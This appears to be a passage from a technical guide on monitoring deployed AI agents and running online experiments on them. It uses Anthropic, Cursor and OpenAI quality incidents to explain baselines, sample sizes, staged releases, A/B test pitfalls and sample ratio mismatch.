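A single baseline for the whole agent can hide a fault in one part of it. Heule and Katz describe how Cursor sets alerts for tool errors. Unknown errors, which Cursor always treats as bugs, trigger an alert when their rate for any tool passes a fixed threshold. Alerts for expected errors use a separate baseline for each tool and each model, because models make mistakes with tools at different rates.

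Keeping a separate baseline for each model prevents a change in traffic from looking like a change in quality. Suppose one model makes errors in 1% of its calls to a tool and another in 4%. If the second model's share of calls grows from 20% to 50%, the combined error rate rises from 1.6% to 2.5%, although neither model has got worse. Separate baselines also expose faults that a combined rate would hide. If the first model handles only a tenth of the calls and its error rate doubles to 2%, the combined rate rises by just 0.1 percentage points.

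Keeping a separate baseline for each combination of tool and model produces more alarms, each based on less data. Twenty tools and ten models make 200 baselines, and three-standard-error limits on all of them would produce a false alarm about every other day. Error rates for rarely used combinations are even noisier, since one error in 20 calls is a rate of 5%. Heule and Katz don't give Cursor's thresholds, but they also describe a weekly job in which a model searches the logs for problems that are new or have recently become more common, then opens or updates tickets for them. During a concentrated effort in early 2026, Cursor cut unexpected tool errors by a factor of ten.

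### Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run its models. The bugs overlapped in time and affected different users.

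The longest-lasting was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

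Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some had a consistently bad experience, while others noticed nothing. Customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud service were much less affected, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of requests, and those using Google's were hardly affected. Anthropic began rolling out a fix on 4 September and finished doing so on its own platforms and Google's on 16 September.

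A second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Claude then occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers undid the change.

The remaining bug, which was the hardest to find, came from new code for choosing each token. Anthropic's account dates this code to both 25 and 26 August. Claude runs across many chips, which must all identify the same token as most probable. Because some calculations used higher numerical precision than others, the chips sometimes identified different tokens, and the most probable one was dropped from consideration. Anthropic had patched this problem in December 2024, but engineers removed the patch because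 they believed the new code fixed the cause.

But the patch had also been hiding a deeper fault. To find the most probable tokens, Claude's servers used a fast, approximate method whose answers were occasionally far off. The errors appeared only when the servers processed particular numbers of requests together, and only with some model setups. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. They rolled it back for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change for that model too, as a precaution.

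### Why tests and early releases missed the bugs

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small "canary" groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks did not reveal the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the symptoms looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change to traffic.

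Dilution is probably another reason. Suppose misrouted requests succeeded 20 points less often than they should have, an invented figure since Anthropic doesn't report the loss. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average success rate would fall by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points. By the sixteen-times rule, with a success rate near 70%, detecting that takes

n = 16 × 0.21/0.0016² ≈ 1.3 million observations per group

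A small early release had almost no chance of revealing the decline. In a canary group of 10,000 requests, about 80 would go to the wrong server, adding 16 failures to the about 3,000 expected anyway. Chance alone typically changes the number of failures by 46.

Anthropic has enough traffic to collect millions of observations, but most have no reliable score. A slight change in what people ask could also easily lower the average by 0.16 points over several days. At the peak, with 16% of requests affected, the same loss per affected request would lower the average by 3.2 points, which takes only about 3,300 observations per group to detect.

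Comparing servers would have made the bug far easier to find. Detecting a 20-point difference between requests on the wrong servers and requests on the right ones takes about 84 observations per group. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, Anthropic would have had 84 misrouted requests in about 10,500. But somebody has to think of grouping requests by server before knowing that servers are the problem. A team can prepare by recording the server, hardware, software version and settings in every trace, then routinely checking each group.

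Anthropic responded with evaluations designed to tell working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate token method with an exact one, even though the exact method is slightly less efficient. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep sending reports.

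Testing two versions of a model on the same tasks can make an evaluation more sensitive without adding tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, compares a model with a cheaper-to-run version of itself in this way, using a one-sided form of McNemar's test. If both versions pass about half the tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, the variance of the difference is a fifth of what it would be with separate sets of tasks, so a fifth as many tasks give the same precision. In one case, compressing some of the numbers that Llama 3.1 8B stores and calculates with lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points. That drop was hard to distinguish from noise in the overall scores, but the task-by-task comparison gave a p-value of 0.00002.

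Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping tasks that are unlikely to flip. On MMLU-Pro, a public set of exam questions, they could remove almost half the questions while keeping most of those that flipped. But a test can detect a fault only if its requests reach the faulty system. Even a very sensitive comparison would have missed Anthropic's routing bug if all its requests had gone to the right servers.

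### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes to the product. The company's model-serving systems were working normally this time.

| Live from | Change | Purpose | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | 7 April |
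| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | Faster, cheaper resumption | 10 April |
| 16 April | Prompt limits on the length of replies | Less wordiness | 20 April |

Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

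The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits for most tasks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* therefore isn't quite right to count this change among those that internal tests failed to catch. Anthropic misjudged which of the two effects users cared about more. It made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the new default. Anthropic restored the high default after more users said that they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

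The change to idle sessions had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that later responses can draw on the reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices. The bug also prevented the program from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

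The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and employees' daily use, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, while a typical test starts from a fresh session. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One, run only inside Anthropic, concerned how the server queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

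The limits on length were meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. The prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final replies unless a task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

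One bad result among many evaluations could be chance, but a matching drop on two models makes that less likely. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks were involved. If a prompt change alters the result on one task in ten, a one-sided paired test needs about 690 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. Removing the sentence from the prompt would have been a sound decision even with fewer tasks, because removing it carries little risk and weeks of worse code could do users a lot of harm.

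Some users looked for evidence in their own logs. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had started editing code before researching it, where it used to research first, and was reasoning less deeply. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic identified. Behaviours like these are useful for monitoring because a team can count them in every session without judging whether the agent succeeded.

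After the incident, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines of the prompt. Changes that might make the agent less capable would go through a waiting period and a gradual release. Anthropic improved its automated code reviewer after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the idle-session bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not.

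These measures would probably have caught the prompt change. They are less likely to catch another bug like the one in idle sessions, because even a broad set of tasks misses a fault that appears only after an hour's pause. The shop could add tests in which a customer returns after a break, or split its live metrics by the longest pause in each session.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures, such as sending a refund to a stranger's account, are so serious that the shop should investigate even a single case at once rather than wait for the failure rate to rise. Before release, the shop has to decide how much reassurance to take from tests in which no such failure occurred.

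If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They credit it to the statistician James Hanley and state it for n above 30.

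After 300 clean tests, the shop can rule out only failure rates above 1%. At 1,000 conversations a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly ten misdirected refunds a day. The shop needs 30,000 clean tests to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

The 300 tests have to be independent. If they are ten trials on each of 30 tasks, the bound may be closer to 3/30, or 10%. The tests also have to resemble real conversations.

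Live monitoring collects runs faster. If the shop handles 30,000 conversations in thirty days and finds no misdirected refunds, the upper bound on the rate of such refunds is 0.01%, provided the shop would have noticed every one. If it would have noticed only half, the bound doubles to 0.02%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that 3/n is pessimistic, and that combining several such bounds makes the result more so. Suppose the shop checks the same 300 runs for five kinds of serious failure and finds none. The bound for all five together is still 1%, because none of the 300 runs had a serious failure of any kind. Adding the five separate 1% bounds would overstate it as 5% of conversations.

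When failures are rare, ordinary control limits are unreliable because the counts are skewed. NIST gives an example with an average of 0.8 events per period. The upper three-standard-error limit is 3.48, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.9%, several times the usual risk. For a daily count, that means a false alarm about every 110 days. Real increases also take a long time to detect. If a failure rate doubles from 0.1% of conversations to 0.2%, the shop needs about 24,000 conversations from before the change and another 24,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

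### Why the timing of a drop does not identify its cause

An alarm shows that the shop's resolution rate has changed, but not whether the agent itself has changed. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users, prompts, retrieved documents, tools and the model can all shift after release. Several may shift in the same week.

Suppose three-quarters of the shop's conversations are about deliveries and a quarter are about returns. The agent resolves 80% of the delivery conversations and 40% of the returns conversations, so the overall rate is 70%. After Christmas, returns grow to 35% of conversations, and the overall rate falls to 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 40% = 66%. If the shop released a new prompt on 27 December, the prompt will seem to have caused the drop even if it changed nothing.

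The shop can correct for this by weighting the new rates by the old mix, which gives 70% again. But the correction works only for differences the shop has recorded. If returns have become harder, perhaps because more customers have lost their receipts, the resolution rate for returns will fall and the agent will again appear to have got worse.

OpenAI faced this problem in autumn 2025, when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had declined. The company's main product metrics showed nothing wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. A bug that made the agent switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

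Users were also running more long sessions and connecting more outside tools. When a session ran long enough, Codex had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, and tests confirmed that its performance fell each time. A user could therefore get worse results from an agent that had not changed, and anyone who simply compared September with October would have blamed whatever OpenAI released in between.

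To narrow down the causes, OpenAI separately tested each type of hardware, each recent version of the program and two months of prompt changes. It ruled out the prompt changes and the web search feature. It also removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off for different users, and moved its employees to the same setup as its customers. Tibo credits an improved feedback command in particular, because it let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that handled the conversation.

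A company that rents its model may not know when the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned, which is cheap and very sensitive to changes in the model. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which customers might expect to be stable. One provider replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details. The shop could run the same kind of check on its supplier's model. A positive result would show only that the model's output had shifted, so the shop would then have to rerun its regression suite to see whether the agent had got worse.

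Chance can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose an unlucky day with a rate of 65.5% sets off the alarm, and the engineers edit the prompt that evening. The next day's rate will probably be close to 70% even if the edit does nothing, because the agent's true rate was 70% all along.

Undoing a suspected change gives better evidence than timing alone. If the rate recovers when the shop restores the old prompt and falls again when it brings back the new one, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation with each switch. But each switch takes days, during which customers' problems keep changing, and the shop would need many switches to confirm a drop of a point or two. Random assignment avoids these difficulties by comparing both prompts on the same days.

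## How an online experiment differs from a staged release

A team can try a new version of an agent on live traffic in four ways. In a shadow run, the new version processes copies of real requests, but nobody uses its output. In a staged release, the team sends a growing share of traffic to the new version and can withdraw that version. In a before-and-after comparison, everyone switches at once, and the team compares the periods before and after the switch. In a randomized experiment, the team randomly assigns users to the old or new version, and both versions run over the same period.

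### Shadow runs

A shadow run can reveal slow responses, systematic refusals and badly formatted answers without affecting customers, because they never see the output. For the same reason, it can't show how they would have reacted. *The A/B Testing Trap*, an essay on testing AI features, recommends three to seven days of shadow traffic before any live test.

Shadow tests suit a model that only writes text much better than an agent that acts. Suppose a shop's live agent refunds a broken kettle while a shadow agent works on a copy of the same request. If the shadow agent has working tools, it may refund the kettle again or email the customer a second time. A shadow coding agent could overwrite files that the live agent is editing.

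Jarmak describes a standard protection against repeated actions, which is to give each external action its own identity. If a program crashes and its replacement tries the action again, the outside system recognises it and can return the earlier result. This could prevent a second identical refund, but it would not stop the shadow agent from sending a new kettle to a customer who has just had a refund, because that is a different action.

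The shop could block the shadow agent from changing anything, but the run would stop resembling real work at the first blocked action. If the refund tool returns an error, the agent will try something else. If the tool returns a fake confirmation, the agent may check the payment system and find no refund. Even an agent that only reads data can be misled, because the live agent may already have issued the refund by the time the shadow agent looks up the order.

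A safer option is to give the shadow agent a private copy of the shop's systems, made when the request arrives. This is close to a pre-release test with fresh requests, and it has the same weakness as replaying logs, because the customer's later messages respond to the live agent. Shadow runs of agents are therefore most useful for evaluating the steps before the first action, such as which tool the agent chooses and how long it takes to choose.

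### Staged releases and before-and-after comparisons

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tries every change to its own code on a small canary group first. Its product for controlling releases can also reverse a release automatically when signals of service health worsen, according to APMdigest. If the shop's new prompt makes every refund fail, releasing it to 1% of customers limits the fault to about ten conversations a day. But a small loss of quality could go unnoticed for a long time at that scale.

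A staged release limits harm, but it may provide little evidence about benefit if the first people to get the new version differ from everyone else. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on some plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the mode stayed optional for enterprise customers and on cloud platforms, to give administrators time to review the change. That order is sensible for a release, but comparing the two groups would be a poor test of auto mode because large companies probably use the agent for different work.

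Even when a team picks customers at random, increasing the share who get the new version can create a false difference between the two versions. Suppose the old and new prompts are equally good, and both resolve 68.8% of conversations on Friday and 73% on Saturday. The shop gives the new prompt to 10% of customers on Friday and 50% on Saturday, and has 1,000 conversations each day.

new prompt = (100 × 68.8% + 500 × 73%) / 600 = 72.3%

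old prompt = (900 × 68.8% + 500 × 73%) / 1,400 = 70.3%

The new prompt appears 2 points better only because more of its conversations took place on Saturday. The shop should compare the prompts within each day and then combine the daily differences, or use only days on which the split stayed the same.

This problem is worse in a before-and-after comparison, because every conversation with the new prompt happens later than every conversation with the old one. The comparison can still show that a large, sudden change occurred, and sometimes it is the only option, such as when a supplier withdraws the old model for everyone.

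### Why random assignment supports a causal claim

The reason for assigning customers at random becomes clear from what the shop would ideally measure.

Each customer has two possible results, Y(1) with the new prompt and Y(0) with the old one. The prompt's effect on that customer is Y(1) − Y(0), but the shop only ever sees one of the two. It has to compare averages between different customers, and that comparison contains two parts:

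observed difference = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | new] + (E[Y(0) | new] − E[Y(0) | old])

Here E means an average, and "new" and "old" refer to the customers who got each prompt. E[Y(1) − Y(0) | new] is the new prompt's average effect on the customers who got it. The part in brackets is selection bias, the difference there would have been between the two groups if everyone had kept the old prompt.

Suppose the shop offers the new prompt to members of its loyalty scheme first. Under the old prompt, the agent resolves 75% of members' conversations and 69% of other customers'. If the shop compares the two groups, a new prompt that has no effect will seem to raise the resolution rate by 6 points.

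Random assignment makes the expected selection bias zero, because a coin toss is unrelated to a customer's patience, problem or writing style. It is also unrelated to traits that nobody at the shop has thought of, which a correction for recorded differences would miss. The groups in any single experiment can still differ slightly by chance, and the standard error accounts for that.

Randomized experiments don't require predictable responses from their subjects, which is why medical trials work on patients. *The A/B Testing Trap* argues that A/B tests also assume a program gives the same output for the same input, which language models don't, but an agent's randomness is another source of noise. For a yes/no result such as resolution, the variance p(1 − p) already includes that noise.

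The causal claim does depend on stable assignment, no influence between the groups, and equal recording of their results.

Each customer should stay with one variant. Datadog's product documentation, *Experiments*, describes the usual method, in which the software applies a hash function to a stable identifier such as an account number. The resulting number looks random but is always the same for that account, and it determines the variant. A customer who writes from a phone without logging in may have a second identifier and so see both variants.

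Datadog excludes anyone who appears in more than one variant. This keeps the groups separate, but it removes frequent customers more often than occasional ones. If people tend to retry on another device after a failure, the exclusion also removes more failures from the worse variant.

A customer's result should not depend on which variant other customers get. Suppose the agent hands more conversations to the shop's human staff under the new prompt. Customers on the old prompt then wait longer too, so the difference between the groups understates the harm.

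The shop must record successes and failures equally well under both variants. If only the new variant's code reports a conversation as resolved when the customer closes the window, the new prompt will look better even if it doesn't help customers more. Datadog suggests having a coding agent read the source code before launch to check that every variant records its metrics correctly.

### Four hard cases for agents

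An online experiment can underestimate the gain from releasing a new variant of a coding agent to everyone when developers in the two groups share a repository. If the new variant writes clearer tests, the old variant can read them and do better work too. Suppose upgrading a developer's own agent adds 3 points to its success rate, and upgrading all of the developer's colleagues adds another point. Upgrading everyone would gain 4 points. An experiment that upgrades a random half of the developers would measure a difference of only 3 points, because both groups gain about half a point from their colleagues.

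One variant's influence on the other can also exaggerate an effect. If the new variant quickly produces messy code that the old variant later has to repair, the new variant looks fast and the old one looks slow. Assigning the whole team to one variant avoids both errors.

**Memory carries over from an earlier variant.** Some agents keep notes about a user between conversations. When an experiment begins, existing users in both groups have notes that the old variant wrote, which the new variant may use poorly. The experiment then measures the effect of switching existing users. That may be what the team needs for its release decision, but it doesn't show how well the new variant would serve someone who had used it from the start. New users can provide that evidence if there are enough of them.

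If the team reuses the same two groups for the next experiment, one of them starts with notes from the variant that just lost. The team should randomly reassign users for each experiment, usually by adding the experiment's name to each user's identifier before hashing it. It should also store each variant's notes separately while an experiment runs, so that it can delete a bad variant's notes when it withdraws the variant.

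**A task outlasts the experiment.** Suppose each variant of a coding agent starts 1,000 long tasks, and the experiment ends after a week.

| | Old variant | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within the week | 900 | 700 |
| Successful among those | 675 (75%) | 560 (80%) |
| Later successes among the rest | 40 | 180 |
| Successful in the end | 71.5% | 74.0% |

At the end of the week, the new variant is 5 points ahead if the team counts only finished tasks, but 11.5 points behind if it counts every unfinished task as a failure. The variant's real lead is 2.5 points, but the team can't know that yet. The team could stop adding tasks after the first week, keep both variants running, and score every task at the same age, say three weeks after it began.

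**A user changes model mid-conversation.** Dropping these conversations from the analysis can make the worse model look better. Suppose each model handles 100 conversations, and the old model completes the task in 70 of them and the new one in only 66. Of the 34 users whose tasks are failing on the new model, 17 switch to another model, while users of the old model stay. Without the 17 conversations that included a switch, the new model has 66 successes in 83 conversations, or about 80%, and appears to beat the old model by almost 10 points.

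The analyst should instead keep every conversation in the group the software first assigned it to. This measures the effect of offering the new model by default, including the effect of some people switching away from it. The switched conversations are also worth examining separately, because a high switching rate is itself a sign of a problem.

Sometimes the model changes without the user choosing to switch. In *Model switches mid-conversation*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the program changed models during a conversation and gave no way to see which one was in use. The trace should record which model produced each reply and who or what caused any change.

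### Choosing what to assign

These cases call for different units of assignment, meaning the thing that the software places at random in one group or the other.

| Unit | Suits | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Single-step features, such as a search box | Mixes variants within a conversation |
| Conversation | Agents without memory | A returning customer may meet both variants |
| User | Agents with memory | Colleagues can still influence each other |
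| Team or organisation | Shared repositories and documents | Few units, often of very different sizes |
| Time period | Shared queues and other common resources | Few units; effects spill into the next period |

When larger units are randomized, more of the influence between people stays within each unit, but there are fewer independent results. Suppose the shop is concerned that customers affect one another through the staff queue, so it gives all customers the same prompt each day and randomly chooses seven of fourteen days for the new prompt. If daily rates have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 × √(2/7) = 1.12 points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 3.1 points. Assigning the same 14,000 conversations individually would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 2.2 points if the conversations are independent.

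The shop should accept that loss of precision only if the queue matters. For most changes to its prompt, customers don't affect each other much, so assigning by customer is the best default. A company whose coding agent works in shared repositories has a stronger reason to assign whole teams. Datadog's software can randomize by organisation.

As with repeated trials of one test task, the analysis has to treat each unit, not each conversation, as one independent result.

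### Testing the experiment itself

An A/A test checks the experiment system by giving both groups the same variant. Any difference between the groups is due to chance or a fault. At the 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 A/A tests should produce a significant result.

The shop can split last month's customers at random into two imaginary groups, compare their results, and repeat this 1,000 times, without running any live tests. If it mistakenly treats conversations with the same customer as independent and the design effect is 2, the true standard error is √2 times the one it calculates, and about 166 of the 1,000 comparisons will be significant instead of 50.

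Reshuffling old data tests the statistics but not the live system. A live A/A test can also catch faulty assignment or missing records. Neither will catch a fault that exists only in the new variant, so the real experiment needs its own check.

That check compares the sizes of the groups. Suppose the shop plans an even split and its records show 51,000 customers on the old prompt and 49,000 on the new one. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from the plan:

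χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

χ² = (51,000 − 50,000)²/50,000 + (49,000 − 50,000)²/50,000 = 20 + 20 = 40

If assignment and recording worked correctly, a value this large would occur about once in four billion experiments. This fault is called sample ratio mismatch. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* explains that the company withholds an experiment's results if the p-value of this check is below 0.0005. For two equal groups, that corresponds to a chi-square of about 12, which the shop would reach with a split of roughly 50,550 to 49,450.

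The ratio alone isn't enough to judge. With 1,000 customers, a split of 510 to 490 has the same proportions, but its chi-square is only 0.4, which often happens by chance.

Crashes could explain the missing 2,000 customers. Suppose the software assigned 51,000 customers to each prompt, one conversation each, but 2,000 long conversations with the new prompt crashed before the software saved a record. Long conversations tend to involve the hardest problems, so the remaining 49,000 are easier than average. The new prompt resolves 71.5% of them, while the old one resolves 70% of its 51,000. The new prompt therefore seems 1.5 percentage points better, a difference of about five standard errors. But it resolved only 35,035 of the 51,000 conversations it received, or 68.7%, so it is 1.3 points worse.

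Deleting 2,000 random customers from the larger group would make the group sizes equal but wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the missing customers were not a random sample. The shop has to either find the missing customers, or fix the crash and run the experiment again.

Missing users can also make a good variant look bad. Microsoft describes a test on its MSN website that increased the number of items in a rotating display from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall, but the group sizes didn't match the plan. A bot filter had wrongly removed some people because they used the new version so heavily. With those users restored, engagement had risen. A filter could remove a coding agent's busiest users in the same way, since their traffic can look automated.

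About 6% of Microsoft's A/B tests had a sample ratio mismatch, according to the same account. The causes included faulty user IDs, effects carried over from earlier tests, errors in joining data and badly chosen filters. It is easy to choose a bad filter when testing agents. If the new variant has a new refund tool and the analyst studies only conversations that used it, the old variant will have no conversations to compare. The filter should use something that happened before the variants could differ, such as the customer's first message asking for a refund.

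To find the cause, Microsoft first checks whether the mismatch appears only in one segment, such as a browser, and then whether it disappears without the filter. Teams that want to check group sizes throughout an experiment need a different test, because the chi-square guarantee applies to a single check. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides one for repeated checks.

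Passing the check on group sizes doesn't prove that the records are complete. If one variant loses the records of 2,000 beginners and the other loses those of 2,000 experts, the group sizes still match, but the groups are no longer comparable.

### Experiments in agent-monitoring products

Companies that sell monitoring software for agents first offered traces and tests on stored data. In 2025, Datadog released a tool that maps an agent's decisions and tool calls, and previewed "LLM Experiments". According to APMdigest, LLM Experiments compares versions on datasets built from real traces or supplied by customers. Despite the name, these were automated tests, not randomized experiments on users.

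Datadog added randomized experiments by buying Eppo, a company that made A/B testing software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the April 2026 launch of Datadog Experiments, which combined Eppo's statistical methods with business data and measurements of software performance. In November, Datadog extended this to agents with a feature called Online Experiments, which InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes as a way to compare agent versions on real traffic rather than only on predefined datasets. Dynatrace, another monitoring company, also advertises A/B testing for AI models.

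The November release is still a preview, and customers must request access. It can compare the cost, token use and custom quality scores of different variants, and Datadog's broader experiments product automatically checks assignment and metrics. Having traces and experiments in one place should help engineers investigate why a variant did better or worse, which an A/B test alone rarely explains.

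Datadog's documentation recommends calculating these metrics from completed traces. An agent that crashes or never finishes may not produce one, so the comparison could leave out the worst runs of a variant that fails this way more often. A customer should count the runs that started in each group as well as those that finished.

*From traces to experiments*, by Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva of Datadog, doesn't recommend an experiment for every change. It says automated tests and a light check on live traffic are enough for a small edit to a prompt's wording. For a new model that handles every request, it recommends a thorough offline benchmark and a staged rollout.

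### Telling users about experiments

In March 2026, a Claude Code user complained publicly that the plans the agent writes before editing code had shrunk to terse bullet lists. An Anthropic engineer replied that this was an experiment on thousands of users. It tested whether shorter plans would make people hit their usage limits less often while still getting similar results on their tasks. The user who complained had received the most extreme variant.

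In the discussion that followed, some people argued that companies should not experiment on users without telling them and letting them opt out. Others thought the term "silent experimentation" was an exaggeration.

A second dispute came a month later, when Anthropic's public pricing page began to show Claude Code only on plans costing at least $100 a month, although it had been part of the $20 plan. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said the company was testing this on about 2% of new sign-ups and that existing subscribers were unaffected. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, doubted this at first because everyone Willison had spoken to saw the new prices. Avasare then explained that changing the public page and documentation had been a mistake, and Anthropic reversed those changes within hours.

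The mistake also damaged the experiment. People outside the 2% saw the treatment too, and some may have rushed to subscribe or gone to a competitor because of it. Their behaviour no longer showed what would have happened without the test. The test also damaged trust among people who weren't part of it. Willison, who teaches people to use Claude Code, began to question whether it was still a safe tool to teach. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported the test amid a wider backlash over the agent's performance.

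Undisclosed experiments have a reasonable defence. A company can usually change its prompt for everyone without asking, and trying the change on a small group first exposes fewer people to a bad change. Telling participants which variant they have may also alter their behaviour or ratings, which would spoil the comparison.

That defence works well for small changes to wording, but poorly when a change costs people money or disrupts paid work. A developer whose agent suddenly writes worse plans may waste hours looking for a fault in their own instructions. Undisclosed tests also make complaints harder to investigate, as Anthropic found when two of its experiments helped hide the bug in Claude Code's idle sessions.

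Companies can disclose a good deal without spoiling an experiment. They can tell all users that tests take place, show a version code that users can quote when they report a problem, and describe the test once it ends. They can also let people opt out, if they offer the choice before assigning anyone to a variant. The comparison then stays fair, but it applies only to people who did not opt out. If users can leave after trying their variant, more will leave the worse one, so the analyst must keep counting those who leave in their original group.

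## How traffic and effect size set the length of an experiment

An experiment has to run until each group has enough conversations to reveal the effect the team cares about. For a yes/no result such as resolution, Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the number needed per group as

n = 2 × p̄(1 − p̄) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. This is the sixteen-times rule with the variance at the midpoint. To detect a rise from 70% to 75%, the shop needs 2 × 0.725 × 0.275 × 7.84/0.05², or about 1,250 conversations per group. With 1,000 conversations a day, each group gets 500.

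| True rate with the new prompt | Conversations per group | Days | Full weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,250 | 3 | 1 |
| 72% | 8,070 | 16 | 3 |
| 71% | 32,600 | 65 | 10 |

The three-day experiment should still run for a full week, because the new prompt might help weekday customers and do nothing for weekend ones. The extra days also bring each group to 3,500 conversations, which lowers the minimum detectable effect to about 3 points. Waiting for repeat contacts adds another seven days.

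The length of an experiment is inversely proportional to traffic. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day would need 6.5 days to detect the 1-point gain, instead of the 65 days needed with 1,000 conversations a day.

### Choosing the effect to look for

The shop has to choose δ before it knows the true effect. It can start from the smallest gain that would change the decision. Each extra point of resolution saves the shop's staff ten conversations a day, which may well justify a new prompt that costs nothing to run. But a ten-week experiment uses traffic that could test ten other ideas for a week each, so the shop may prefer to look for 3-point gains and miss some smaller ones.

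Past experiments show which effects are realistic. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) collects figures from companies that run many tests. In thousands of experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, the effect was rarely above 0.3%. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search raised bookings by a total of 6% over 18 months, and the average successful one added 0.3%. Those are mature websites, and a young agent probably has more room to improve. But Heule and Katz say most progress on Cursor's harness came from small optimisations that added up, with only occasional large steps.

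GrowthBook's *How much traffic do you need to test AI features reliably?*, a guide from a company that sells experiment software, recommends calculating the sample size for an optimistic, an expected and a pessimistic effect. The three rows of the shop's table could represent these effects. If the pessimistic row needs a larger sample than the shop can collect, the team knows before the experiment starts that it may miss a modest improvement.

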